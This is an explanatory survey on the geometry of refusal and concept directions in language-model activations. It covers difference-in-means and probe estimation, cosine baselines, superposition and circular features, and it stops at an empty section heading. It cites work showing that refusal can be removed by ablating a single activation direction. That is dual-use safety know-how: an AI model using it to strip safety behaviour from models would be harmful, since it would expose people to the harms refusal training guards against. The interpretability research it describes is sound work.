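# Refusal and concept directions in language model activations: linear geometry, low-rank structure and change under fine-tuning

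## Activations, directions and subspaces

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train most publicly used models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence. While a model runs, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers can ask geometrical questions about it. For example, they can ask whether the activations for refused requests lie to one side of those for answered requests, and whether pushing an activation towards that side makes the model refuse.

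Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends on one direction in activation space in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. This finding fits the linear representation hypothesis, a broader conjecture that models represent many or all concepts as directions. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. The main research questions are whether refusal and other concepts really are directions, how to find such a direction in a given model, and how fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) affects it.

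### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. In the standard design, the vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, and this number is the model's width. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists widths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Llama 2 7B, 8,192 for Llama 2 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

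The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. If xᵢ is the activation of token i at the start of a layer, then

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

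Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Unrolling the two equations shows that the residual stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks so far. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each block. After the last layer, a final matrix maps the activation to a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

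Because the design is additive, whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can therefore add or subtract a vector at a middle layer and expect later layers to respond. The additive design also gives the individual coordinates no special standing. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that acts on it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything in particular. If a concept has a direction, that direction may involve every coordinate a little.

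### The position before the reply

Chat models are networks of the same kind, and they too only continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template makes the sequence a conversation by putting marker tokens around the user's and the assistant's turns. The markers differ between models. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same original model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message.

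Researchers usually look for refusal in the template tokens that follow the request, especially the last one. As the equations above show, attention at position i covers only tokens 1 to i, so the last token of the prompt is the first place where one activation can draw on the whole request and the whole template. The model also computes the first word of its reply from this activation, and that word matters a great deal. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reports, citing a measurement by Qi and colleagues, that the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training differ mostly over the first few tokens of the reply, and that the difference drops sharply after that.

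Activations only a few tokens apart can encode different information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the full prompt. They formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered were closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the prompt. They conclude that the earlier position encodes the model's assessment of harm and the later one encodes its decision to refuse.

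Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, give further evidence that activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn are informative about whether a conversation is harmful. They inserted these tokens at intervals into harmful and harmless replies and trained a linear classifier on the activations there. It distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, well above the accuracy of a classifier that used the most recent word of the reply. In the Llama 3.1 8B activations they plotted, however, the two classes overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated only as the reply went on.

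### Directions, components and cosines

A direction is a vector of length one. Write it r̂. The component of an activation x along r̂ is a single number, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, r̂·x. Multiplying that number back onto r̂ gives the projection of x onto the direction, (r̂·x)r̂, which is the part of x that lies along it. Subtracting the projection leaves a vector with no component along r̂:

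x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

If x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the component of x along r̂ is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The projection is (3, 0), and subtracting it from x leaves (0, 4). If r̂ is instead (0.6, 0.8), the component is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the full length of x. The subtraction then leaves (0, 0), because x points in the same direction as r̂. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the same subtraction removes the component along one direction and leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every token to test whether a model uses a direction when it refuses.

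The component depends on how long x is. Cosine similarity removes that dependence by dividing by both lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3/5, or 0.6. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, here 36%. A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to a share of 16%, and whether that is small depends on the number of dimensions.

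### What chance looks like in thousands of dimensions

The cosine between two random directions in a space of d dimensions is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√d. Rotating the space doesn't change the cosine, so we can take the first direction to be (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the unit vector along the second direction. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, and the square root of this average is the typical size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this derivation and a typical cosine of 0.051 for 384 dimensions.

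In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, but in 500 dimensions the values cluster tightly around zero, as a plot in *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) shows. In a simulation in *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), at roughly the width of Llama 3.1 70B, 99.9% of random cosines were within 0.036 of zero. For a model 4,096 wide, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.4 between two directions in that model is about 25 times larger, and chance alone would practically never produce it.

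Real activations are not random directions, however, so 1/√d can be too easy a test. Luisto computed the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in several older models. The average was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT, whereas random vectors of that width would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. Vectors that share a large common part have high cosines whatever else they represent. Researchers work with differences between activations partly because subtraction cancels the common part, but the remainder isn't necessarily random. A safer baseline is a set of directions computed in the same way from unrelated or shuffled prompts.

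It is also a mistake to read too much into a cosine near zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence that independent concepts have orthogonal directions became much weaker once others observed that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. At a width of 4,096, that is several times the chance level, yet projecting one direction onto the other keeps only about 1% of its squared length. The cosine alone can't establish whether harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model, so Zhao and colleagues also ran interventions to test this.

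### Subspaces, rank and singular values

One direction may not be enough to represent a concept. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. One direction generates a line through the origin, and two that are not on the same line generate a plane. The subspace's dimension is the smallest number of directions that generate it. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper on how layers pass information to one another, describes a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations that has an identifiable function. An activation's projection onto a subspace is the sum of its projections onto mutually orthogonal directions that generate the subspace. A vector can lie in a subspace and still have a small cosine with each of these directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) shows that in an n-dimensional space, the cosines can all be no more than 1/√n, which is 0.1 for n = 100.

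When activations are stacked as the rows of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the smallest number of directions whose weighted sums can produce every row. For refusal, each row might be the activation on a harmful request minus the activation on a harmless one, at the same layer and position. If every row points the same way, the rank is one, however many rows there are. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank one because every row is a multiple of (1, 2).

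Ordinary rank is brittle. Change the last row to (3, 6.1) and the rank jumps to two, although the rows still point almost the same way. The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows how small the change really is. It writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each vⱼ is a direction in activation space, orthogonal to the other v's. Each uⱼ also has length one and lists how much of vⱼ each row contains, relative to the other rows. The singular value σⱼ is the strength of the piece, and by convention the largest comes first. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. In the altered example, the singular values are about 8.44 and 0.03. The matrix has rank two, but it is very nearly rank one because the first direction accounts for more than 99.99% of that sum.

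Rows from a real model always vary somewhat from prompt to prompt, so their ordinary rank is usually the maximum the matrix allows, which is 128 for 128 difference rows at a width of 4,096. Researchers therefore use measures that take account of the sizes of the singular values, such as threshold rank, stable rank and entropy-based effective rank. Arditi and colleagues obtained their refusal direction from the difference in means, which is the average of the harmful activations minus the average of the harmless ones. This is a single vector even if the underlying differences spread over fifty dimensions, so it is not evidence that those differences have low rank.

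### How a base model becomes an aligned model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training turns it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The first stage is normally supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. Next comes preference optimisation, in which the model trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training reinforces those that score highly. The scores may come from a second model that has learned human preferences. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe of this kind, which includes safety examples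 in supervised fine-tuning and adds none in its reinforcement-learning stages. Other developers' methods differ. Arditi and colleagues class the Qwen and Yi models in their sample as aligned by fine-tuning and the Llama and Gemma models as aligned by preference optimisation, and they found a refusal direction in both groups. Developers of open models often publish both the base and aligned versions, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a pair that *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses as an example. Because the two versions have the same layers and width, one can run identical prompts through both and compare their activations number by number.

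Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the new matrix is W′ = W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, B might be 4,096 × 8 and A 8 × 4,096. The correction then has a rank of at most 8 and contains 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. At that matrix's own output, the change in activations stays within 8 dimensions, but the later layers are nonlinear and can spread it over many more, so a low-rank change in the weights doesn't by itself imply a low-rank change in the activations.

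## Theories of how a concept can be a direction

The idea that a direction can represent a concept is older than chat models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that in the word vectors of a small recurrent language model, pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apples" minus "apple" is close to "cars" minus "car", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen". They tested this on 8,000 grammar questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", choosing the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the predicted vector. Their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time.

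The method works better on some analogy tests than on others. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test and less than 30% on a larger one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the modern form of the idea, the linear representation hypothesis. They call any property of the input that a network represents a feature. Under the hypothesis, each feature i has a vector aᵢ and, for a given text, a strength zᵢ, and the activation is the weighted sum

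x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The strengths may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. One reason given for expecting this is that each layer begins with a linear map, so the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) is one of several papers that try to explain why training would produce such representations.

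### Reading, changing and counting dimensions

Researchers use the word "linear" for several claims that can be true separately. One is that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, can detect the concept. Another is that adding a multiple of some vector to the activation changes the concept without changing other concepts. A third is that the concept is one-dimensional, so activations that differ only in that concept lie along a line.

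A probe may read a concept that the model never uses, and steering along the probe's direction could then have no effect. A concept that occupies a plane can still be read with two linear probes instead of one. A probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues, who studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time about whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% of the time about whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

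### Word pairs and the two vectors of a concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that the three claims are connected, at least at the model's last step. There the final activation λ(x) for a text x meets an output vector γ(y) for every word y in the vocabulary:

P(next word is y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept. For the concept male⇒female, the pairs include (man, woman) and (king, queen). The concept has an output-side representation γ̄ if the difference within every pair, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), is a positive multiple of γ̄. This relaxes the constant offset of 2013, since the differences must share a direction but can vary in length.

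Linear reading follows directly. In the ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king", the normalising constant cancels, so

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ̄

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The vector γ̄ therefore works as a probe on the final activation. It also avoids a weakness of ordinary probes. If most French text were about men, a probe trained to detect French could learn to rely partly on gender, but γ̄ would not include that correlation.

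Changing a concept requires a vector on the input side. Adding cλ̄ to the final activation changes the log-odds between any two words y₁ and y₀ by c times λ̄·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). A vector λ̄ that changes only the concept W must therefore have a positive dot product with W's γ̄ and a dot product of zero with the γ̄ of every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues call such a W and Z causally separable. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.

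The vector used to read a concept and the vector used to change it can point in different directions. Suppose the output-side vectors are (1, 0) for concept W and (1, 1) for concept Z. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both concepts, since its dot product with each vector is 1. Adding (1, −1) raises only W, since the dot products are 1 and 0.

### Why cosine depends on the coordinates

The cosine of 0.71 between the two output-side vectors in this example depends on an arbitrary choice, so it isn't evidence of a strong relation between W and Z. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A leaves all products between them unchanged. With a suitable A, the vectors for W and Z become (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is zero. The activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 3), and its products with the two vectors are still 2 and 3.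 The model therefore assigns the same probability to every word in both versions. As Park and colleagues note, the training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so its value is the same for both cosines. Stretches and shears can change cosines in this way, unlike the rotations discussed in the previous section.

They therefore looked for a different inner product, one in which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They call it a causal inner product and estimate it as

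⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

Cov(γ) is a d × d matrix that describes how the coordinates of the output vectors vary together across the vocabulary, counting every word once. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the output vectors vary more. A change of coordinates A turns Cov(γ) into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the A's in the formula cancel, so the result is the same in all coordinates. Multiplying by the inverse also converts the reading vector into the changing vector, λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, so one can construct a steering vector from pairs of words alone.

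The formula assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even under this assumption, a family of inner products with d free parameters satisfies the conditions, and the formula is the simplest member.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical. They estimated each concept's direction from counterfactual pairs, leaving out the pair being tested. The differences within pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did, for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. In a steering test, they used the phrase "Long live the", which the model was most likely to continue with "king", and added increasing multiples of the male⇒female vector. "Queen" became the most likely next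 word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Across similar prompts, the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

Most of the 27 concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. This is weaker evidence because the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out. Lee and colleagues add that whitening (rescaling by the inverse covariance) can by itself make random vectors almost orthogonal.

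Two limitations also keep the theory from covering refusal. First, Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs apply only to the last layer, whereas most steering experiments act on middle layers. Second, the theory requires concepts to have pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as a concept that has no such pairs, and refusal seems to lack them too, because it is a property of a whole reply. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues extended the account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

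### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed its own orthogonal direction, a model with 4,096-dimensional activations could represent at most 4,096 features, which seems far too few for everything that appears in text. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models use superposition, meaning that they store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. The number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a small threshold grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

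"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The paper cautions that it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

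Features in superposition interfere with one another. When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, a linear reading of each of its two neighbours gives 0.31, although both are absent. A nonlinear step can remove the negative readings and filter out small positive ones, but this fails when several features are active and their errors add up. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/64 in magnitude. Twenty other active features of strength 1 would then cause an error of about 0.07 if their contributions had random signs, and 0.31 if they all had the same sign. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once.

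Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, estimated how many dimensions a model needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. If the decoder may be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If each feature must be readable by a linear probe, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The k² comes from interference between features. To keep the total error below ε, each of the k active features may contribute at most ε/k, and random directions have cosines that small only when there are at least about k²/ε² dimensions. In both cases, for a fixed k, the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But with linear probes, doubling k requires almost four times as many dimensions.

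Their analysis also separates the vector that a feature adds to the activation, aᵢ, from the probe vector that reads it, bᵢ. The reading of feature i is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all features j, so it is accurate if bᵢ is nearly orthogonal to the other features' a-vectors, even if the a-vectors are strongly correlated with each other. In Garg and colleagues' example, the a-vectors for "cat" and "happy" lie at an acute angle, but two well-chosen probes read both features perfectly. A high cosine between two concept vectors therefore doesn't prove that the model mixes up the two concepts.

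When there are more vectors than dimensions, many different weighted sums can give the same activation, so it isn't obvious which vectors are the real features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) partly answers this by showing that if the features occur in sufficiently rich combinations, any other efficient set of vectors that reproduces all the activations must use at least twice as many vectors for some inputs.

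### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged the assumption that each feature is one-dimensional. Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so they needed a test for whether a plane holds one feature or two. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts a and b in one of two ways:

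- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude could be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog could be an example, if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. Points on a unit circle are a good candidate. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Because real data never meet these conditions exactly, the researchers instead measured how reducible features are.

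To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called latents. They grouped latents with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

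They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having the circles is not enough for a model to calculate with them.

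The researchers intervened on the activation at the token for the day or month. They fitted a linear map from the activation's five main directions of variation to a circle, moved the activation to the point for another day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. They then measured how far this shifted the model's scores from the original answer towards the correct answer for the new day or month. In early layers of both models, the intervention had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. It usually worked better than replacing the five main directions. When the researchers moved the activation to other points in the plane, including points off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. A plane found with the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 gave similar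 results at that layer. It kept its effect at layer 6, where the map fitted at layer 8 had none.

These experiments are good evidence that a two-dimensional representation can control the answer. They don't rule out that the model normally uses other information too, because the intervention averaged away the rest of the activation. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues in which models handle cyclic concepts with their ordinary base-10 addition. A circular representation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model calculates by rotating around the circle. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

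Engels and colleagues accept that their features are still linear in the sense that a plane is a linear subspace. They replace the sum of one-dimensional features with a sum of low-dimensional ones, each in its own subspace that is nearly orthogonal to the others. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) instead gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, and treats a concept such as "bird" as the region where several attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs, are all above their thresholds.

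### Curves and the distances along them

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask what determines the shape of a feature within its subspace. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them. For example, years lie on a line, while dates lie on a loop where 31 December is next to 1 January. They first hypothesize that values and representations correspond one to one and continuously. If so, the representations form a manifold, here a curve or surface, with the same topology as the values. A loop of dates would therefore give a loop of activations, though that loop could be bent.

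The second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two representations is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance D² between the values. If the representations are vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos. Close to D = 0, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)D², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) × D apart. Because the length of a path is the sum of such small steps, the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. Straight-line distances between far-apart points on the manifold need not be proportional to the distances between their values.

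In GPT-2, the order of the years 1900 to 1999 along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances did not match, because recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues tried a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.99. They chose this scale after equal spacing had failed, so the fit is a weaker test than the 0.99 suggests. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the circular distance they had assumed from the start gave a correlation of 0.97. They usually had to project the embeddings onto a few dimensions first, and the dimensions they dropped often showed clear structure too.

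One proposed explanation for why curves bend through extra dimensions is that this makes more functions of the value z linearly readable. An arc in a plane is enough to read off z, but reading z² and z³ as well takes more dimensions. Another explanation, from *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), is that circles and similar shapes come from symmetries in how often words occur together.

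Numbers have become the main test case. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* lists reports of helices, periodic features and separate codes for decimal digits. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that an ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variance in how Llama 3.1 8B represents a count of characters. But models don't always learn such shapes. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a probe that placed numbers on a circle by their last digit was 84% accurate in a model trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11% accurate, roughly chance, in one trained on three-digit addition.

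Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested how often a shape that a probe finds is really the representation of the intended concept. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B add and multiply two-digit numbers, and treated each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing as a separate case. For each case, they asked whether the concept can be decoded, whether the activations form a definite shape, whether the shape remains after removing related concepts, and whether changing it affects the answer. Without preprocessing, decoding succeeded in 89% of 1,620 cases. But in 81% of the 1,330 cases where they could test for related concepts, the shape came from one of those concepts, and only 46 cases passed all four tests. The tests are strict, and some failures are expected because the last digit of a product depends entirely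 on the last digits of the two factors. Even so, work on refusal may face the same problem, since harmfulness, topic and tone are all related to refusal.

### One hypothesis or several

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis is really a family of claims, and that its members differ in which representations they count as the same. If two models give identical outputs and their activations differ only by a change of coordinates, a claim about representation should come out the same for both. What one can claim therefore depends on which changes of coordinates one allows:

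| Allowed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map and shift | Exact rank (of centred activations), subspaces and their dimensions |
| Rotations and reflections, shifts, and scaling everything equally | Also cosines, effective rank, and rank relative to a threshold such as 95% |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts only | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

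A general change of coordinates also affects probes and steering vectors differently. If it multiplies activations by a matrix A, it multiplies steering vectors by A too, but it multiplies probes by the inverse transpose of A, as in the word-pair theory. Computing a cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore assumes a particular geometry. Yao and colleagues use the refusal direction as an example of shifting assumptions. Arditi and colleagues added their difference-in-means vector at its original length, but scaled it to length one before removing it from activations. Both interventions worked, but they tested slightly different claims, because the vector's length mattered only when it was added.

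Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model's cosines are facts about that model, whatever other coordinates were possible. But they reply that anyone who wants to generalise beyond that model must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs.

The versions also differ in what would refute them:

| Version | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
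| Linear reading | A linear probe recovers the concept on new kinds of prompt | Only nonlinear probes recover it |
| Linear change | Adding a vector changes the concept steadily and leaves separable concepts alone | The effect reverses or depends on the prompt, or other concepts change too |
| One dimension for every feature | Each feature varies along a line | A single irreducible feature that the model uses |
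| Superposition | There are more features than dimensions, with few active at once | Features number no more than dimensions |
| Multi-dimensional features | Some features need a plane or more, and position within it affects behaviour | Every such feature splits into independent or non-overlapping parts |
| Manifolds | Order and path lengths match the concept's own values | Neighbouring values lie far apart, or path lengths fit no distance chosen in advance |

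The circles are already strong evidence that not every feature is one-dimensional. The claim that some features are directions is much harder to refute, because showing that one concept is not a direction does not rule out the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only when it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. For refusal, this means testing each version of the claim separately. If refusal turned out to occupy a concept cone, a set of directions that all affect it, the one-dimensional version would be false, but a linear probe could still detect refusal and a single vector could still change it.

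## Estimating a direction from recorded activations

Researchers need a candidate direction before they can test whether refusal is a direction. The simplest methods require only labelled prompts. The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and computes a direction from the recorded vectors. Methods can give different directions because they optimise different things. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied models that either decline a factual question they can't answer or give a wrong answer. On the same 549 activations from Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe and the difference in means gave refusal directions 63° apart, a cosine of about 0.45.

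### Difference in means

Let μ₊ be the average activation on the prompts that should produce a refusal and μ₋ the average on those that should not. The difference in means is

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

and dividing δ by its length gives a direction. Of all directions, this is the one along which the two averages are furthest apart. The gap along a unit vector u is u·δ, which is largest when u points the same way as δ. The method has no settings to tune, and it ignores how the activations vary within each class.

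The main weakness of δ is that it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, even if it is unrelated to refusal. δ can also merge separate directions into one. Suppose a model represented refusals about weapons along (1, 0) and refusals about privacy along (0, 1). δ would point halfway between the two directions if the prompts were split equally, and closer to (1, 0) if more of them were about weapons.

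### Linear probes

A linear probe gives each activation a score w·x + b and predicts refusal if the score is positive. Logistic regression, the usual way to train one, converts the score into a probability pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·xᵢ − b)) and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The vector w, scaled to length one, is the probe's direction. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method, has an explicit formula:

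w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no classifier does better than this one.

An example in two dimensions shows how δ and w come apart. Suppose that refused prompts have mean activation (2, 0) and answered prompts (0, 0), and that within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then δ = (2, 0), so the difference in means gives the direction (1, 0). The formula for w gives

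Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.36) × (2, −1.6)

which is (0.78, −0.62) after scaling to length one.

The probe puts a large weight on the second coordinate even though both classes have the same average on it. This helps because the two coordinates share noise. If the second is unusually high, the first probably is too, for reasons unrelated to refusal. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the class averages at 2 but lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. With the same number of prompts in each class, accuracy rises from 84% to 95%.

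The better classifier therefore describes refusal less accurately. Reading (0.78, −0.62) as a description of refusal would wrongly imply that refused prompts have lower second coordinates. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about the same mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. If one sensor records a signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat, the best classifier subtracts the second from the first, giving both sensors weights of equal size. They call w a filter, which extracts a signal, and distinguish it from the pattern the signal produces in the data. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along δ.

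Marks and Tegmark (2023) show in *The Geometry of Truth* that when a concept's direction is not orthogonal to that of another varying feature, logistic regression tilts the probe away from the concept's direction to reduce interference from the other feature. On Llama 2 models' activations for true and false statements, difference in means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening along its directions changed the models' outputs more. For refusal, though, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) cites work in which probes often had higher precision than difference in means.

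Probes also overfit easily. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate 256 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new prompts shows whether a probe works. Kazei reduced the activations to 16 principal components before training each probe, and tested it on prompts used in neither step.

### Principal components of paired differences

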